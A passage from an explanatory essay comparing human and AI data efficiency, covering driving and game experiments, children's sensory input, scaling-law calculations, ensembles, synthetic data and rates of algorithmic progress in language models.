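This fits Tesla better than Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, which at the same speed is only about 70 times the 16-year-old's waking hours. But miles driven are only a rough guide to miles used in training, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Also, a car's computer has little memory, so its network has to be small,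 and small networks generally need more data to reach the same performance.

Patel's other example is operating robots remotely. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended work. But the person has spent decades using their own arms, and mainly has to learn how the controls map onto movements they already understand.

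### Training after pretraining

A fairer comparison might start after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. By then the model has had something like a general education, so if it learned like an educated person, it would need only a short course for each new profession.

In practice the courses are enormous. Patel describes companies that hire specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, or to write realistic securities filings, so that models can learn from their work. He estimates each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of the open models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 used 37.5 billion and 45 billion tokens after pretraining, about 190 and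 225 times what a person takes in by adulthood. Fine-tuning the largest *K2-Horizon* model on demonstrations took 330 billion tokens, 1,650 times the human total.

Those tokens cover many skills, so the multiple for a single skill is much lower. If they cover a thousand skills equally, each skill gets 330 million tokens. A person who takes a 200-hour course at 2,000 words an hour gets 400,000 words, so the multiple is about 800. The thousand is a guess, and dividing the tokens among more skills would lower the multiple.

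Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using RL to train a separate expert model for each domain, then teaching one model to imitate them all. Its RL method, GRPO, favours attempts that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Patel says models make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

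The philosopher Toby Ord offers one explanation for all these attempts in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A model can learn at most roughly 16 bits from each token of text, because that is the information needed to pick one token out of about 100,000. Once the model has learned which words are likely, the next token is easier to predict and provides less information. Ord estimates a gain of about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

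An RL task that the model either passes or fails gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. It gives the full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a 99 percent success rate, the average is 0.08 bits. A 10,000-token attempt gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token attempt, which long software tasks can require, gives at most a hundredth of that. Ord concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

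Ord's figures are upper bounds, and the one for pretraining is probably too high. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity by its number of training tokens and gets about 3 bits per token, but this assumes that each parameter stores around 30 bits. In memorisation experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Morris and colleagues, models could store only 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store less than 0.4 bits per training token. With this lower pretraining figure, Ord's ratios fall by about a factor of ten, assuming models retain everything they learn from RL.

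Ord himself points out that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always worth knowing, while much of the information in internet text is about the exact wording of hastily written comments. Tasks with partial credit can also supply more than one bit per attempt. He suspects that RL makes models much better at the tasks developers choose but little better at others, which would fit Patel's account of models acquiring skills one at a time.

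The low information rate can't fully explain the human advantage, because people often get very little feedback too. Someone who spends a month on a project and fails gets one verdict at the end. But they also see which steps went wrong along the way, and RL that rewards only the final result makes poor use of such observations.

### What evolution contributed

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to compare a newborn with a network whose parameters start out random. On this view, pretraining is the model's substitute for evolution, and only the data used after pretraining should be compared with the data a person learns from.

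Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't specify the strength of each synapse, and almost all of what an adult knows must come from experience.

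A small genome can still hold a very good learning procedure, along with innate drives such as curiosity that direct a child's attention to useful experience. Patel thinks this is what evolution produced. He cites Adam Marblestone, who argues that the most important discovery was the set of loss functions, the quantities that the brain learns to reduce. That would explain the gap, but the gap would still be real, because a learner with a better procedure needs less data. Developers might rediscover a simple drive like curiosity with fairly little compute, but finding substitutes for drives that evolution tuned over many lifetimes could take a lot.

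Patel also points to the training that follows pretraining. If trillions of tokens only brought a model level with a newborn, or even a school leaver, it shouldn't then need hundreds of teachers to learn its next skill. This is his stronger reply because it doesn't depend on how much information a genome can carry.

### What children see and hear

Children learn what most words mean by seeing, touching and using the things they refer to, and a word count omits this experience. Patel accepts that counting sensory experience could raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 billion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would be 3,300 times a person's rather than 165,000 times, and at 100 billion it would be 330 times.

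Measured in bits, a child may receive more data than a model. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child has taken in about 1.15 petabytes of visual data by the age of four, 57 times the size of a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. But 10 bytes (80 bits) a second is too high for each fibre. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports about 7.5 bits a second for each retinal cell in awake mice, and *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two kinds of cell in guinea pigs. A figure of 10 bits a second is reasonable. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20 percent to the information from the first.

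That makes about 12 million bits a second. *The restless brain* estimates that only 1 million bits a second leave the retina, and that only about 10,000 of those reach the input layer of the visual cortex. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens contain about 130 trillion bits, at roughly 4 bits per token.

| Estimate | Bits per second | Total by age 12 (bits) | Compared with the model's text |
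|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rate | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 | 240 times as much |
| Corrected rate at the retina | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | 18 times as much |
| Lower estimate at the retina | 1 million | 2 × 10^14 | 1.5 times as much |
| Arriving at the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | about a 65th |

The result depends mostly on where along the visual pathway one measures. Even a measurement at the right place would not show how useful the data is, because a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives many bits but learns almost nothing.

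People born blind provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that current algorithms resemble the brain's, says that vision makes up more than 99 percent of sensory data. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are as intelligent as everyone else except at tasks that directly involve the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument, adding that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million language tokens. Deaf people are weaker evidence, because a child who grows up with sign language still sees plenty of language.

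Blind children still receive data through their other senses. If those senses supply just 1 percent as much as the corrected rate for vision, a blind child receives 24 trillion bits by the age of 12, about a fifth of the information in the model's text. But the example does show that general intelligence survives the loss of nearly all the data that makes a sighted child's total so large. Models also increasingly learn from images. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes adding about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text to the training of Kimi K2, so a comparison that counts what children see should count these tokens too.

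### What adults already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew it to hide particular cues without changing the rules or layout. They recruited 120 people to play each version without telling them the goal.

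| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks plus decoys everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textures that hide which surfaces are solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with platforms and ladders all different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
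| All these kinds of cue hidden | about 20 | 40 |

People went through nine times as many different game positions in the last version as in the original. They moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

Dubey and colleagues also trained an RL agent, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, and in 6,500 when new textures removed the familiar cues. The agent needed about 4 million in both versions. It started with no knowledge of keys or ladders, so disguising them made no difference. It learned more slowly only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, because its type of network tends by design to treat similar images similarly.

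The agent therefore needed 1,300 times as many key presses as people did on the ordinary version and 600 times as many on the altered one. Hiding all the cues made people 11 times slower on the larger game. If it slowed them as much on the smaller one, the ratio would fall from 1,300 to about 120. By this estimate, knowledge of objects accounts for one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the agent.

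Prior knowledge may account for more of the gap than this comparison shows. So many players gave up on the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average may still leave out some of those who struggled most. Those who finished still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and knew that games have goals. On the other hand, the agent's results average only the training runs that succeeded. Newer agents learn much faster than this one did, and can beat a human baseline on many Atari games after two hours of play.

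Some critics of the usual comparisons conclude from such results that sample efficiency mostly reflects what a learner already knows. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already had almost two decades of general training. Byrnes accepts this, but objects that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If that worked, he argues, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

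The critics answer that the resulting network might be too big to fit in a car. One of them gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a huge improvement on today's systems, but two years is still several hundred times more than 30 hours. The same critic still agrees with Byrnes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing.

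### Learning from a few examples

Large language models can learn some things about as quickly as people do. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can start writing code with a new programming library after reading the documentation. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's parameters stay the same. The model works out the new rule from its context, the text it can refer to while answering. DeepSeek-V4's context holds a million tokens, as many as a person hears and reads in about 500 waking hours at Patel's rate.

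Deep learning doesn't always need thousands of examples. The same network looks very inefficient when it starts from random parameters and very efficient once it has good general knowledge to build on. A reader of Patel's essay suggests that models may even learn a new language in context from less material than a person would need. The same reader thinks next-word prediction is an unfair comparison, because people are much worse at it than models. Some of the trillions of tokens used in training go toward making models better at this task than any human is or needs to be.

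However, Frank (2026) notes in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that in-context learning typically emerges only after a model has trained on far more data than a child receives. What a model learns in context is also lost when the context ends, unless someone saves the text and supplies it again, whereas a person who spends 500 hours learning a trade keeps most of it. Developers also pay hundreds of experts for each skill, which they would have little reason to do if a few examples were always enough. They evidently need the additional training for skills that are hard to convey in a document or that a model has to perform reliably.

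### The gap that remains

Small models trained on about as many words as a child hears provide the most direct comparison for language. In the BabyLM Challenge, which Warstadt and colleagues organised, contestants trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The best of them beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding, so models can learn those abilities from a tiny fraction of the text Llama 2 used.

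But these models are far less capable than a 13-year-old. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the most impressive of them failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two. The contest also let developers train their models on the same text as many times as they liked.

Children and models still differ in how they learn vocabulary when the models learn from the same kind of speech as children. Frank analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a given word grow as t^κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies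 the odds by more than a thousand. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed close to 1. This suggests that no single ratio describes the gap, since children need fewer and fewer examples as they grow while the models don't speed up. But the comparison is between fitted curves and relies on parents' reports of which words their children say. Some of the acceleration could come from children getting better at speaking. Children's memory and processing speed also improve with age, which has no counterpart in a model.

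The quality of the data could explain part of the gap. Linguists quoted in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) point out that text is less rich and varied than a child's surroundings. Variety in the language alone seems to help only a little. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), models trained on speech from more children's homes, with the total amount held constant, got better at predicting new speech but showed no clear improvement in grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) attributes the gap to several causes, including model design, training methods and training data.

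For practical skills, the rough comparisons that allow for earlier experience give similar answers. The game experiment suggests that models need about 120 times as much data as people, the driving figures suggest 70 times for Waymo and 3,600 times for Tesla, and the guess about fine-tuning suggests 800 times. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The true gap may be smaller for models that already know a subject well, and it is close to nothing for a notation they can learn from one example. It may be larger for robots, which still can't do open-ended physical work after millions of hours of demonstrations, so nobody yet knows how much data they would need.

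## Can models be trained to learn from less data?

Researchers have trained models to learn from less data in small experiments. Models trained on 100 million tokens of text, half of what a person takes in by adulthood, have matched models trained on ten times as much. A game-playing agent has beaten the human score on more than half of a set of Atari games after two hours of practice. But most of these methods use extra compute to reduce the data needed, so they help a developer who is short of text more than one who is short of chips.

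### How much data would unlimited parameters save?

The simplest way to save data is to use a larger model, and the scaling law gives a limit to the saving. Take a compute-optimal model with N parameters and D training tokens. Suppose an infinitely large model reaches the same loss with D′ tokens. Its parameter penalty is zero, so its data penalty has to equal both penalties of the first model:

B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

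For a compute-optimal model, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the parameter penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Substituting this gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving doesn't depend on A, B, E or the size of the first model. It is a factor of 8.5 with DeepMind's unrounded 2022 constants (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and 7.1 with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

The factor is much larger if the first model is small for the amount of text it read. If it read m times the optimal number of tokens for its size, then

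D/D′ = (1 + (β/α)m^β)^(1/β)

| Tokens read by the first model | Saving, 2022 constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal number (m = 1) | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 times the optimal number | 29 | 29 |
| 100 times the optimal number | 144 | 179 |

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is close to the last row. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 91 times the optimal number. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would need only 90 billion. Most of that 166-fold saving comes from undoing Meta's choice of a small model that is cheap to run.

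Neither factor would close the gap with people. An infinitely large model trained on a person's 200 million tokens would have a predicted loss of 3.73. A model with 54 million parameters could match that loss if it were trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

Even these estimates of the savings may be too optimistic, because the formula is least accurate for large models trained on little data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five such runs from their main fit. Each had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute.

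Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, attribute some of the formula's errors to its treatment of the two penalties as independent. In their measurements, extra data helped large models more than that assumption allows. They propose

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own training runs, this reduced the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. The exponent k cancels out of the derivation above, but including it changes the best-fitting α and β. The interaction they measured implies that k is less than 1. If the loss still falls at the same rate when only one resource grows, the saving for a compute-optimal model becomes 7.1^k, which would be 4.8 if k were 0.8.

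### Synapses and parameters

Perhaps people need so little data because the brain is so large. It has around 100 trillion synapses, about 60 times the number of parameters in the largest open models in Li's study. The largest closed models are rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, which would reduce the ratio to 10.

If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain's parameter penalty in the scaling law would be 0.007, so a larger brain would gain almost nothing. The human advantage in word counts is about five orders of magnitude. Size could then explain about one of these when the comparison is with compute-optimal models, and about two when it is with small models trained on far more text than is optimal. Size may matter more for driving. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is about 3,000 times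 fewer than the brain's synapses.

A brain-sized transformer would also be a poor use of compute. Training it on 200 million tokens once would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of Chinchilla's training compute, and its predicted loss would be 3.74, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Animals evolved under a different constraint, since they can grow more synapses but can't live long enough to gather trillions of examples.

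Equating synapses with parameters is a rough convention. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that the synapse count understates the brain's capacity. But much of the neuron's detail may do nothing useful. Engineers, for example, describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, though in a computer it only switches on and off. Most synapses also have little to do with language, and the scaling law describes transformers, which learn differently from brains.

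### Getting more from the same text

A larger model doesn't automatically make better use of limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what developers could do with a fixed supply of text and unlimited compute. They chose this problem because each year web text grows by about 3 percent, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

They started with 200 million tokens of web text and used more compute in the two standard ways, by adding parameters and by making more passes (epochs) over the text. Both eventually caused overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although under the scaling law, loss should fall with every added parameter. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

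They then increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter can stay large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, which discourages the model from learning one-off details. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With the learning rate and number of epochs adjusted as well, larger models were better again. Their losses followed

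L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. By this formula, an infinite model would reach 3.43, and the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match it.

Averaging the predictions of several models, known together as an ensemble, worked better still. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they read the text. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One possible explanation, from a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that data often contains several clues to the same answer and each network tends to learn only some of them, so networks with different starting points complement each other. The best ensembles used models that overfitted slightly, trained with twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

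Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much data, or 750 million tokens, to reach the same loss. At 16 epochs per model, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. Training a 600-million-parameter model on the 750 million tokens for eight epochs would take about a sixth of that compute.

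An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of this. The researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a single student model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth of the compute to run. Distilling even a single model into a new one of the same size helped.

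The savings were similar when the researchers used up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the savings will persist with more data. That is a long extrapolation, since open models now train on thousands of times more text.

Kim and colleagues report an even larger reduction in data, 17.5-fold, for extra training in mathematics. They trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while a model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Much of the gain came from better training settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have this change. The eight copies together also used more training compute than that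 model if each read the text more than about 2.3 times.

### The tenfold saving

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open challenge to reach the lowest possible loss after training on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Halfway through training each model, the developers began running layers 15 to 24 five times for each token instead of once, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters.

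In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, described a method that takes less compute than training many models from scratch. They collected many snapshots of one or a few models during training. In each two-epoch cycle, they raised the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, lowered it again to let the model settle on another, and saved a snapshot. After the first eight snapshots, each new one learned partly from the predictions of the one before it. They then used a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight to give each snapshot in the average.

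To measure data savings, they compared each loss with the losses of standard models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The same comparison gives the savings for the two simplest methods here:

| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.80 | 2.3 times |
| One model | 4 | 3.37 | 4.0 times |
| Eight models averaged | 256 | 3.05 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.00 | 12 times |
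| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.99 | 12.9 times |

Ordinary methods account for a good part of the result. Using a model suited to small datasets and training it on the text four times cuts the data needed by a factor of four, partly because the standard models do very badly with only 100 million tokens. Savings of more than tenfold also look more dramatic than the improvements in loss that produce them. A drop in loss of only 0.06 raised the savings from 10 to 12.9 times, because the standard models improve slowly in this range.

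The largest standard model has roughly a billion parameters, so training it on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. The eight-model ensemble took about 80 times as many, including the repeated layers. q0 reached the same loss after about 56 epochs instead of 256, which cuts the compute to about 30 times the standard model's. Running the result also takes a lot of compute, because the best 256-epoch version of q0 uses 128 snapshots, all of which have to process every token. Eight snapshots are enough for the tenfold saving, though. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the snapshots into one model but haven't tried it.

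The BabyLM Challenge limits how many times a model can train on the same text, so contestants can't rely on hundreds of epochs. In the smallest 2026 track, the training text can contain at most 10 million words, and a model can process at most 100 million words in total, counting repetitions. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading entry as of early September, which Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, produced. The entry used compact restatements of texts to leave room in the word limit for other material, and later training required the model to use information from earlier in a passage.

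Qiushi Engine's second model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, up from 42.02 for its first. The best model from any other team averaged 41.80. The leading entries scored between 36.1 and 40.7 percent on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5. Training on ten million words, even with ten passes, evidently wasn't enough for these models to learn much about the physical world.

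### Making new text

Another way to stretch a small dataset is to have a model rewrite it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times as a Wikipedia-style article. Adding these versions to the training data lowered a 300-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this multiple to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

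Writing the 32 versions takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, roughly ten times as many as training the small model for 16 epochs on the original text. The method also depends on Llama, which was itself trained on trillions of tokens, so part of the saving may come from knowledge the small model gained from Llama, though the researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, generates extra training text using a model trained on the same text as the final model. It finds pairs of related documents and trains the generator to write one from the other. The final model can then learn connections between documents through ordinary training on the generated text. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have provided.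 Developers still need computing power to search the documents, train the generator and produce the new text.

Some researchers have tried training models on data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model learns language faster if it first learns to predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. The model must infer the rule from the first few grids and apply it to the next ones. A first stage of 164 million tokens of this data improved a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, by 5.7 percent. They also found that training needed 1.4 to 1.6 times fewer steps to reach the same performance. Because the first stage is so short, the method appeared to save both data and compute.

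A later test casts doubt on this. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced most of the improvement with the original set-up, but it almost disappeared when they chose better starting values for the parameters. When they held total compute constant, training partly on cellular automata or other synthetic data never beat training only on language, even with just 100 million tokens of text, which they could repeat. Adding the synthetic stage on top of the normal compute budget helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but made no difference with a billion. The models also gradually forgot what they had learned in the synthetic stage.

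In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let models create their own curriculum. One network writes short computer programs, and another learns to predict the programs' output. The first is rewarded for programs that teach the second something related to what it has recently been learning, so it gets little reward for random noise or patterns the second already knows. As the researchers used more compute, the second network got steadily better at predicting text, images and music, although neither network had trained on any of these. The researchers did use some natural data to choose training settings.

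The transfer is remarkable, but a network can't learn facts, such as when a museum opened, from the output of arbitrary programs. It still needs natural text for those, and Stern and colleagues' results suggest that it might forget its self-taught skills while training on that text. The method also takes a lot of compute. The networks trained for up to 34 billion generated tokens, about 340 times as many as the Slowrun challenge provides, and the program writer needed training as well.

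### Practising in a predicted world

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses real experience to learn a model that predicts what its actions will do. It then practises by trying many more actions inside the model, which can reduce the amount of real data it needs.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns Atari games by predicting how each possible action will change the game and what reward will follow. Before a move, it picks a few candidate actions, simulates their consequences, and runs more simulations of the promising ones. It also reviews old moves as its predictions improve, so it can learn from the same experience more than once.

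After two hours of real play per game, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 times the human baseline. The mean was 2.43 times, raised by a few very high scores. It beat the human score in 15 games but failed badly in some of the others:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
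| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The agent does best in games that frequently reward quick reactions. In Private Eye, rewards are rare and success requires long plans, so an agent that acts at random may find nothing to learn from. People can guess which objects might matter before earning any points. In nine of the 26 games, including Private Eye, the human score was also higher than that of every other deep learning agent in the comparison.

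Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing the game. It first trained on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside the video model it had learned. The model could learn most of what the actions do even when only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier systems that had learned from 100 times as much data. Robots might learn in a similar way from ordinary video plus a small number of recorded demonstrations.

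Both agents replace real experience with computation. EfficientZero V2 runs its network repeatedly for each move, and Dreamer 4 trains a large video model and then generates every imagined game. Steven Byrnes argues that this makes them a poor comparison with people, because someone rehearsing in their head takes in little new experience at the time. If an agent needs millions of imagined games, he thinks that number matters even if it played only a few real ones.

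Developers don't yet use a general version of this method for language models. Reinforcement learning for language models has concentrated on mathematics and programming, where running a program takes less compute and is more accurate than having a large network predict the result. Learned simulators would be more useful where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics, but they are much harder to build there than for a video game. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in learned simulators, and they still use far more driving data than a person does.

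### Does saving data use up spare hardware?

For language models, the largest data savings require enough compute to use up spare chips. Reducing data needs tenfold in the Slowrun challenge took 30 to 80 times as much training compute. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, as Kim and colleagues assume, that increase would take two and a half to just over three years. Developers could use these methods to keep improving their models after new text runs out, but that would continue the existing trend, not cause a jump.

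The benefit may also be small for a model already trained on most of the internet. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the corrected scaling law predicts that ten times as much data would lower the loss by only about 0.013, roughly half the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. However, the formula is unreliable this far from the experiments it was fitted to. The methods should help more in specialised fields where good data is scarce, and the extra compute is more manageable there because the datasets are small.

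A few methods save a modest amount of data without a matching rise in training compute. Stronger weight decay adds almost no arithmetic, though its benefit applies to models that are very large for their data. With Muon, a newer algorithm for updating parameters, a model learns more from each step. Averaging four snapshots from the end of a single epoch lowered the loss in the Slowrun setting from 3.80 to 3.77 with no extra training, but running the averaged snapshots takes four times as much compute.

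Distillation can free some hardware even when training is expensive, because a developer pays for the ensemble once and then runs only the student.

The compute needed to learn from less data may keep falling. In three months, q0 cut it from about 80 times that of ordinary training on the larger dataset to about 30 times, using variations on fairly old techniques. Kim and colleagues think there are more easy gains to find, because developers with plenty of text have had little reason to look. To free chips during training, though, a method would have to use less compute than ordinary training, which requires at least another thirtyfold improvement on the 2026 figure.

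## How quickly have training algorithms improved, and in what steps?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of two or three a year since 2012, though serious estimates range from 1.6 to well over ten. Almost all the improvements were small. The main exception is the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced was modest in small models and grew as developers trained larger ones.

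### Comparing two methods

Researchers measure a gain in compute efficiency by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same level of performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^18, the gain is threefold.

OpenAI published a long-run measurement of this kind in 2020. Its researchers looked for later image classifiers that needed less training than AlexNet to match its 2012 score on the ImageNet photo collection.

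| Network | Year | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 15 months, and no single step cut it more than 4.3-fold. The gains were faster over shorter periods on some other tasks. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute to match AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing predecessor from a year earlier.

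The method can only measure progress on tasks that were already possible. When an idea makes an ability possible for the first time, there is no earlier compute figure to compare against. OpenAI's researchers thought such advances accounted for more of the conceptual progress than the gains they could measure.

### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. They fitted scaling laws that allow for progress over time to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Over ten years, that reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

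Later estimates differ in what they count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale, so it includes some progress in post-training, the stages after pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained their own small models using each year's published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares most of the earlier estimates and adds his own guess.

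| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60, with an overall best guess of 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

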